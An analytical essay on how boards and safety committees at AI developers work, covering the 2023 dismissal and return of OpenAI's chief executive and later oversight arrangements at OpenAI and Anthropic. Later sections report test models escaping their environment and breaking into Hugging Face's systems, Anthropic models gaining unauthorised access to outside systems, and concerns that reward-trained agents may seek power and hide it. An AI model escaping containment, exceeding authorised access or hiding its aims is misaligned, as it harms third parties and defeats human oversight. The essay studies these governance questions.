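None of these cases shows whether personal liability prevents disasters. Food executives had faced possible prosecution for decades before the DeCosters sold contaminated eggs, so the threat did not deter everyone. But nobody knows how many other executives cleaned up their factories because they feared prison.

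### The companies that avoided disaster

Case reports mostly leave out companies that avoided disaster, so they can't show how often a safety measure works and can make a useful one look worthless. Suppose 900 of 1,000 companies have a board safety committee, and a committee halves the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. Nine companies with committees and two without would then have disasters. Someone who read all 11 case reports would see that most of the companies had committees, and might conclude that committees are useless.

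Boeing and Massey both had safety committees when something went badly wrong, but that does not show that other companies' committees fail. Blue Bell could lead readers to overestimate the value of such committees. Its board had no food safety committee when the company had an outbreak, but other food companies without one may have avoided outbreaks because they had careful managers or were lucky.

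Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Before the *Columbia* accident, NASA's list of critical hazards contained 5,396 items. NASA had approved exceptions for 3,233 that could each destroy a shuttle and its crew, and had left more than a third of these exceptions unreviewed for ten years. The accident showed that foam damage was the hazard that mattered. A safety director reading the list beforehand would have had thousands of others to worry about, although the overdue reviews should have been a warning.

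The *Columbia* investigators tried to correct for this by studying organisations with good safety records. The US Navy had run nuclear reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its reactor programme kept safety decisions and their funding separate from managers responsible for costs and schedules, and its director served for at least eight years. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force, had a similar separation. The failure rate was about 2.9% for launches it checked, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches.

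These examples make separate funding and authority look more promising, but the investigators chose the organisations because they were successful. The Navy also had strict training and decades of experience with similar reactors. The Air Force may have used more reliable rockets than commercial customers did, which would explain part of the difference in failure rates.

Inquiries into near misses could provide better evidence because they would include some organisations that caught a problem in time. NASA recently examined the 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner, whose thrusters failed on the way to the International Space Station. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the two astronauts later returned safely in another spacecraft. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the inquiry found "overly risk-tolerant" leadership and that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, also blamed schedule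 pressure. NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, although nobody died. AI developers could likewise let outside investigators examine their near misses, including those in which a safety committee delayed a release and the model turned out to be dangerous.

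## The dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023

OpenAI's board in 2023 had many of the features recommended in safety proposals. Half of its members were independent directors with no shares in the company, and a majority of the board could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman. He returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

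### A nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit business to raise money. Investors could earn only a limited multiple of what they put in, and the nonprofit's board governed the business. Microsoft invested $13 billion over five years, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, but it had no board seat and no vote on who the directors were. Employees also had a financial stake in the business.

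Six people sat on the board in November 2023.

| Director | Position | Part in the dismissal | On the board after Altman's return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Lost his job and his board seat | No, but rejoined in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President and board chair | Lost his board seat, then resigned as president | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Voted to dismiss Altman | No |
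| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of the website Quora | Voted to dismiss Altman | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted to dismiss Altman | No |
| Helen Toner | AI policy researcher at Georgetown University | Voted to dismiss Altman | No |

Because OpenAI's nonprofit had no stockholders, a majority of its directors could remove Altman and Brockman from the board. A majority could also remove directors who criticised the company. Altman had tried to remove Toner after she co-wrote a paper criticising OpenAI's safety practices, according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies*. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had also supported her removal at one point.

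In the same testimony, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The board had nine members at the start of 2023, and three left during the year for various reasons. If they had stayed, the four who voted against Altman would have been one vote short of a majority.

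### Five days in November

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). OpenAI's announcement the next day said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023). Brockman was supposed to stay as president but resigned within hours. He later said Murati was the only manager who had known in advance, according to Fan and Nguyen. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning.

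On Saturday, news outlets reported that the board wanted Altman back because of pressure from investors and staff. According to Sutskever, the directors also considered a proposal from Anthropic that weekend to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, though he did not know which side had approached the other first. He opposed the merger, but the other directors were more receptive. The talks soon ended because Anthropic saw practical obstacles.

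OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. Her answer made sense in principle, since the mission was to benefit humanity, not to preserve a company. But it can't have reassured employees whose jobs and savings depended on OpenAI.

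On Sunday the board announced that it stood by its decision as "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Murati refused to sign the statement. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Shear soon threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence against Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

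At about 2:30 on Monday morning, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction. She replied, "Sam this is very bad." Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research group. *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023) treated the move as complete, but it never took place.

The same day, employees sent the board a letter threatening to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated them and resigned. The employees wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too.

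Signature counts differ mainly because people kept signing. Hetzner (2023) reported over 500 on Monday, Fan and Nguyen give nearly 670 out of 700 employees, and Field gives more than 750. Field's figure is probably closest to the final count. OpenAI had about 770 employees, so roughly 97% signed.

By Tuesday the two sides were negotiating over a new board. Altman proposed Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’* describes text messages in which Altman asked Microsoft executives whether they could accept this board. The executives discussed more than a dozen other candidates, and Nadella objected to two because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Nadella later testified that Altman had started these discussions and that OpenAI's board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions. Asked why none of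 his candidates had a background in safety, Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem.

OpenAI announced the agreement late on Tuesday 21 November, California time. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs without board seats, and the three directors Altman had proposed formed the new board. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 with three new directors, including Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested in November. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

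### What the witnesses said under oath

Much of this detail emerged because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued the company in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning its nonprofit mission. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The verdict was unanimous, but Michigan Public notes that the jury did not reach the central questions of the case. The trial therefore did not establish whether Altman had misled his board.

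Toner testified that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior", not a single event. The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). She has also said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. McCauley similarly said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and that senior managers had brought them complaints.

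Sutskever set out many of those complaints in a 52-page memo requested by the three independent directors. He accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent the memo only to those directors, using a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would stop the discussions if he heard about them.

Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever suggested several people the directors might interview, but he did not speak to those people himself and knew of no discussion among the directors about speaking to them. In his deposition, he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

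The most specific safety allegation involves GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced less than two weeks before the dismissal. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that reviewed new models. Murati testified that Altman falsely told her the company's lawyers had decided a new model did not need this review (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She was describing what Altman told her directly, whereas Sutskever had no first-hand knowledge of it. When lawyers asked Sutskever in 2025, he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review.

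Altman denied all this. California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* reports that he testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings".

Every witness had an interest to protect. Altman was defending his job, and Toner and McCauley were defending their controversial decision to dismiss him. Murati and Sutskever have both founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI. But Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He had far more to lose than to gain by damaging Altman's reputation, which makes his criticism more credible. The text messages are also good evidence because people wrote them during the crisis, before they knew how it would end.

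### The outside review

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between the board and Altman and "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". It also found that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons for dismissing him.

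WilmerHale criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important partners and without letting Altman respond. The firm accepted that they had the authority to dismiss him but found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) presented this as a finding that the board should not have fired him. The summary states only that the board did not have to fire him, and it does not state that he had been honest.

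OpenAI never published the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes, so outsiders cannot check the summary against the evidence. Taylor and Summers, who led the committee, had both joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. A finding that he had to leave would have restarted the crisis. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, but that he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

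According to both the review and the former directors, the board no longer trusted what Altman told it. The two accounts differ mainly over whether that was a safety problem.

### Whether money and staff outweighed the board's votes

Many interpret the episode as showing that directors' legal power can be overridden by whoever controls the money and the staff. Caputo thinks it confirmed Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita's doubts about whether unusual corporate structures could restrain the profit motive.

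The four directors had the legal power throughout to refuse to resign and keep Altman out, but they might then have governed a company with almost no employees. Microsoft made the threat of a mass departure believable by offering to hire everyone. Nadella testified that he "wanted to hang on to the band" and to stop Altman and Brockman from joining Google or Musk or starting their own company. Microsoft also needed OpenAI's technology. It could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, and Nadella described the result as "a massive dependency", according to GeekWire.

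Employees also had money at stake. They had been waiting to sell some of their shares to investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after Altman returned. Some employees no doubt signed the letter out of loyalty to him or anger at the board, but how much each motive mattered cannot be determined from the signatures.

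Even employees who agreed with the board had a reason to leave if they expected others to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee's shares are worth $1 million if the team stays together and $100,000 if most of it leaves, and that Microsoft's offer is worth $800,000. The employee does better on average by taking the offer if the chance of a mass departure is above 22%. If the offer were worth only $200,000, the chance would have to be above 89%. A generous offer can therefore start a mass departure, much like a bank run, and each new signature on the letter made that departure look more likely.

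This interpretation would be wrong if most of the staff had been bluffing. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, and nobody had to carry out the threat. The board also won some concessions: Altman and Brockman lost their seats, D'Angelo kept his, and Altman had to accept an investigation. People with complete control over the outcome would not have needed to concede so much. The best evidence against the interpretation would be an AI developer whose board dismissed a popular chief executive, faced similar threats and kept most of its staff, but no such case is known.

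### Whether a better-prepared board could have won

Nadella blamed the board's handling of the dismissal, which he called "amateur city". Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and said the directors were inexperienced "in board matters".

The board's biggest mistake was probably appointing Murati as interim chief executive without making sure she would defend its decision to dismiss Altman. She had supplied much of the evidence against him, and staff knew and respected her. According to Toner, Murati wanted to see which way opinion was moving and would not serve unless the board could make the decision look legitimate. Toner said Murati did not realize that her own support would have done this.

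The directors also failed to explain their decision. They had some reason for secrecy before the vote, since Altman had already tried to remove one of them, but that reason no longer applied once he was out. They could then have told employees and Microsoft what he had allegedly misrepresented, perhaps without naming the people who had complained. Instead, staff had to decide whether to support a leader most of them liked without any examples of what he was accused of.

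A better-prepared board would have interviewed the people named in Sutskever's memo and agreed on a plan with the interim chief executive before the vote. It could also have asked Thrive for an assurance that the share sale would continue, although that would have risked a leak.

The main evidence against blaming the board's execution is that Murati and Sutskever knew the allegations better than almost anyone and still ended up supporting Altman's return. Sutskever said he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. This suggests that once a collapse seemed likely, a good explanation from the board would not have been enough. If messages showed that ordinary employees knew the details that weekend and still wanted Altman back, that would be further evidence that the board could not have won.

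Better preparation would have improved the board's chances, largely by preventing the panic that changed Sutskever's mind. Microsoft would still have wanted to keep the team, and employees would still have wanted to sell their shares, so the board would still have needed support from someone with influence over the staff. By Monday the board had lost the support of OpenAI's interim chief executive, chief scientist and largest investor.

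### Whether the dispute was about safety

If the board did not dismiss Altman over safety, the episode might be weak evidence of how a safety dispute would end. The board did not give safety as a reason when it announced the dismissal, and Shear wrote at the time that the directors had not acted over a specific safety disagreement. Murati testified that her own concerns were "completely management related".

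However, directors can't oversee safety if they don't believe what the chief executive tells them. Boeing's directors had a similar problem when Dennis Muilenburg assured them that the 737 MAX was safe. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid witness for Musk, testified that if Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely said it didn't need one, no board could accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe.

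The allegation about GPT-4 Turbo is some evidence that the dispute was related to safety, but it was only one item in a long memo. Board minutes or messages showing that the directors discussed the allegation mainly as a matter of public danger would be much stronger evidence, as would a full WilmerHale report that contradicted the summary. The link to safety would be weaker if the lawyers had in fact exempted the model.

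Even if safety was part of the reason for the dismissal, the episode does not show how employees would react if a board blocked a release because of alarming test results. Many people joined OpenAI because they worried about dangerous AI, and some might have supported directors who could show them the results. But tests can be hard to interpret, and staff might not have accepted a delay based on unclear results. According to Lopatto (2026), Toner testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the deployment safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash".

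### Whether the three tools would have changed the result

Another safety director would have made little difference, because the board already had enough votes to fire Altman. Its members had poor information and had to choose between tolerating his behaviour and firing him.

A board safety committee could have helped with both problems if it had received reports directly from the deployment safety board and had the power to approve releases. Its members could have checked for themselves whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review and, if it did, held the model back until the review was finished. Some employees would have complained about a delay of a few weeks, but they would hardly have threatened to resign together, and the share sale could have continued. However, a committee could not have settled the complaints about Altman's treatment of his executives, so the directors might still have wanted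 to replace him.

Protection from removal would have made Toner's seat safer and given the directors more time to investigate. It would not have kept them on the board on 21 November, because they agreed to resign. Directors who are protected from removal can still resign if they decide that staying would destroy the company.

A ring-fenced safety budget might have eased one of the tensions behind the dispute. On the Sunday of the crisis, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed colleagues that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss", according to Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026). Scott said one cause was that ChatGPT's success had drawn staff and chips from research to products. Compute reserved for safety would have protected only the part of that research that counted as safety work.

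A ring-fenced safety budget would have done little for the board once the crisis began. It might have kept some researchers in their jobs, but it could not have paid everyone else, and OpenAI's compute came from Microsoft. A board in that position would need a contract obliging its supplier to keep providing compute after a change of leadership. It might also want a temporary ban on the supplier hiring the developer's staff, although California courts are hostile to agreements that restrict where people can work.

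Personal liability could have mattered earlier if it had covered false statements about safety reviews. If the law had required Altman to certify that GPT-4 Turbo had passed every review it needed, the directors could have checked his certificate against the company's records instead of relying on screenshots. They would have had a specific reason to give publicly for dismissing him if the certificate was false, and they might have reconsidered if it was accurate, because that would have disproved one of the allegations. In either case, employees would still have stood to lose just as much if the company collapsed.

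The power to approve releases is therefore the most likely of these measures to have changed the result, because the board could have used it without forcing staff to choose between the company and its chief executive. None of the measures would have given the directors a good chance of winning once most of the staff had signed the letter.

### How much one case can support

This one clear failure disproves the idea that legal control by directors with no financial interest is enough to restrain a frontier AI developer. It doesn't show how often such boards fail, because nobody knows how many disputes ended quietly with a chief executive agreeing to delay a model.

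Several circumstances in 2023 also made OpenAI's board unusually weak. A share sale was about to make many employees rich, one investor could hire all of the company's employees, and three empty seats had left a small group of directors to act alone. A board might do better at a developer with several large investors and no share sale under way. But the same pressures could be stronger at a publicly traded company, where a dismissal could reduce the value of employees' shares within minutes.

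A victory for the board might not have made AI safer. If the directors had held firm and the staff had carried out their threat, Altman and most of OpenAI's researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit could overrule them. Six months later, Toner and McCauley still stood by the dismissal, but they argued in *AI Firms Mustn’t Govern Themselves, Say Ex-Members of OpenAI’s Board* (Toner and McCauley, 2024) that AI companies also need outside regulation. Their experience supports that view, though it does not show that a regulator would have withstood the same pressure.

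## How boards at AI developers have been rebuilt and tested since 2023

OpenAI's board safety committee now has an explicit power to halt releases, and its chair has testified that the committee delayed at least two. But nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about the problems that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic has sold shares to the public, but trustees who own no shares choose most of its directors. This arrangement has not yet been tested by a serious public dispute.

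### OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit that controls it, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a 26% stake, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that monitors the deal, describes the outcome as a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal but still contrary to its charitable mission.

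The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out most of the terms. The foundation owns a special class of stock that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. Investors therefore cannot choose the board, even though they own most of the company.

On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission to benefit humanity, not stockholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the ordinary rule for public benefit corporations.

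The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, not the company. It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The company and the foundation had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. That should cover how OpenAI trains and tests models as well as when it releases them. But the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that the contract is not public, so outsiders don't know which decisions count as safety decisions.

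Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired the committee since 2024. According to Fortune (2025), he told the Associated Press that it deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including chatbots that harm people's mental health and models that could help someone build a weapon. He cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information they get. This access would not help if executives also kept a problem from the company's board.

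Stokel-Walker reports that Sam Altman or his designee still decides first whether a model is safe enough to release, and that the committee can then intervene. OpenAI's policy on severe risks also lets its leaders act without waiting for the internal Safety Advisory Group. The committee therefore appears to have the power to stop a release rather than a duty to approve each one, although the contract may set different terms.

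The foundation could weaken these arrangements later. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to give up its sole right to appoint the company's directors, and advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The attorney general could use that time to go to court, but has no veto. OpenAI's planned share sale makes this risk more pressing, and Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the foundation and the committee will keep their rights after the sale.

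### Nine directors with two jobs

Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, the critics' scorecard. The foundation's board is supposed to check the company's board, so these nine are largely checking themselves. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

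In both jobs, the nine directors have a legal duty to consider only the mission on safety issues. The overlap could still matter when they decide whether something is a safety issue, because a director who regards a delay as a commercial question could weigh investors' interests.

Some directors also have business interests of their own. The scorecard lists several:

- OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker, about two months after the restructuring. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras.
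- Altman owns about $1.7 billion of Helion, a fusion company that has discussed selling power to OpenAI.
- Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an AI company that is an OpenAI partner.

Not For Private Gain adds that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

None of the critics' examples shows that a director put a private interest ahead of safety. Such interests would matter most on the Safety and Security Committee, whose members The Decoder listed in 2024 as Kolter, D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. A shareholder in a supplier might gain if OpenAI grew faster, but delaying one model by a few weeks would probably make little difference to Cerebras.

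OpenAI promised that most of the company's directors would be independent, but the agreement lets the board itself decide who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so every other director would qualify if independence only meant not being an employee, but fewer would if it also ruled out material financial ties to the company.

To address the overlap, the agreement requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties from the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers. It also gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director, besides Kolter, who served only on the foundation's board.

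### Paul Christiano joins the committee

OpenAI filled that second place on 9 September 2026 with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the company. He sits on the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

*OpenAI Report Card* calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum and suggests it was a public relations move after the Hugging Face break-in. The California agreement calls for "at least one current" foundation director to serve only on the foundation's board, which might seem to rule out a newcomer, but Delaware's version, in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), simply requires two directors who are not on the company's board, including Kolter. Even the scorecard accepts that the appointment met the requirement.

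Whatever OpenAI's motives, Christiano is an unlikely choice for a company that wants a compliant director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He described these numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

He gave two main reasons for his concern. AI may soon be able to do AI research by itself, which could make progress much faster. Developers also train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

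Christiano joined because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion", including by slowing development where necessary. He said his decision neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

He is the committee's second AI expert without a seat on the company's board. The two may still be a minority, because if the other members are the same as in 2024, three of the five also sit on that board.

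The committee may also lack staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full time to help it oversee the company. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026), but they work for the executives the committee is supposed to check.

The foundation can remedy this. The company must give the foundation the staff and model access it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore have its own analysts if the foundation's directors wanted. But Taylor's testimony suggests they may not see this as a priority. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

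### The delays Kolter described

The best evidence that a board has held back a frontier AI model comes from Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more data before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He said nobody at the company had resisted.

Kolter testified under oath, but he was describing his own committee's work at a trial in which OpenAI had to defend its conduct. He did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted, and neither OpenAI nor the committee has published the reasons for them. A two-day delay to finish a report would be much weaker evidence of restraint than a two-month delay over a dangerous capability.

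The lack of resistance is also hard to interpret. Executives may have complied because they knew the committee could order them to, which would mean its power worked well. Or the committee may have asked only for delays that did the company little harm. A clearer test would be a delay that Altman opposed and that gave a competitor time to release its model first.

OpenAI has publicly announced delays without crediting the committee. In July 2025 it postponed the release of a model that anyone would be able to download, to run more safety tests, according to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). This may have been one of the two delays Kolter described.

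In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test of the committee

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

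A power to halt releases would not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during internal testing. According to OpenAI (2026), one of the models involved was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. The committee's broader authority over safety practices could have helped, but only if its members had known that the tests were unsafe.

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. The company fixed a server that crashed on 4 July and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI has acknowledged that its systems for monitoring models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

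It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about this. If nobody did, OpenAI had the same weakness as Blue Bell, where managers apparently did not pass bad news up. If the committee did know, it apparently failed to get the tests stopped. Part-time directors could hardly review every suspicious event in a company running thousands of AI agents, but they could have asked which tests ran without monitoring.

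After the break-in, OpenAI said the committee was overseeing its investigation and receiving regular briefings on new security controls. It also planned to review the findings with the committee.

Critics asked whether the models had already reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards even during development. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that "a plain reading" suggested they had. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this, but said that the incident was unprecedented and that the committee was overseeing a thorough review. This shows that the committee had a formal role, but not that it changed anything.

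In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model, and would delay its development until the right safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a frontier AI developer committed to slowing a model's development because of cyber risks.

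OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. The largest planned run of this kind was still on hold at that point, and restarted on 28 August. OpenAI said that the new security work had come at "great cost" and that monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the work it monitored. The announcement explains these decisions in detail but doesn't mention the board or its safety committee.

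In late September OpenAI decided not to release another version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns. The committee's part in this decision is also not publicly known.

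| Date | Model | Who publicly prompted or announced the delay | Committee's known role |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Downloadable model | OpenAI | None stated |
| By May 2026 | Two or more unnamed models | Kolter, in court | Formally requested at least two delays |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 | US government | None stated |
| August 2026 | Astra | OpenAI | None stated |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, after researchers raised concerns | None stated |

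OpenAI's committee is therefore the only board body at a frontier AI developer publicly known to have delayed a release, and no board is publicly known to have cancelled one. The committee may have privately influenced the August and September decisions. But managers already had strong reasons to be careful after the break-in, and the public scandal, government pressure and worried staff can explain their restraint without the committee's involvement.

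The committee could test managers' claims better if outside experts reported to it. In November OpenAI announced that staff from four research organisations would work with it as "embedded assessors". Altman had promised such people "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen these relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to people it had not already approved.

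### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. The founders hold 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, which lets them choose the other three directors.

The founders run the company but cannot replace the majority of the board that oversees them. The trust can replace that majority but cannot sell the company or change its charter by itself. Outside investors provided most of the money, but they cannot replace the board majority, sell the company or change its charter without help.

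Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties. At a Delaware company, the board ordinarily has to propose a charter amendment before the stockholders vote on it. The trust's four directors could therefore block an ordinary amendment at the board, and the founders could block it in the stockholder vote.

When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Under such a rule, the founders could not weaken the trust alone with 50.1% of the votes, but other stockholders could not weaken it without the founders' support.

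That protection may not last. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the founders lose their special voting power once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days. Ordinary investors would then have much more influence over stockholder votes, including the choice of the three directors the trust does not appoint.

The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could either preserve Anthropic's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called relying on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

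Frazier also had not seen an explicit requirement in the prospectus that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* does require the board's approval in some cases, but the company can rewrite the policy.

Anthropic has already used that freedom. In February 2026, Axios reports, it dropped a promise to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. The company argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. Under the earlier policy, the board had to approve changes and consult the trust, so both presumably had a chance to object.

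The trustees may have found the argument convincing, since a developer that pauses alone could hand the lead to a less careful rival. But pressure to grow would also be a reason to drop the promise, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more because neither the trustees nor the directors have publicly explained their reasoning.

Anthropic has limited some releases. In June 2026 it released a safer version of its most capable hacking model, and its head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". It isn't publicly known whether the board or the trust insisted on this caution.

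It is also not publicly known how the board or the trust responded to Anthropic's own security incidents. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after staff accidentally gave them internet access during testing.

There is also no public case of the trust dismissing a director or of its four appointees outvoting the founders. The hardest test would come if those directors wanted to hold back an important model that the founders wanted to release. The founders could not vote them out, but a public dispute could cut the value of employees' shares, and similar pressure helped defeat OpenAI's board in 2023.

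### Scoring what developers put in writing

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, published a comparison of 12 developers' safety frameworks, which describe how a company will identify and limit severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that only three described meaningful board oversight of risk.

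The study used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each one, a framework could score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A score of 0% meant the framework did not mention the practice, 50% meant it covered the practice moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% meant it met the highest possible standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

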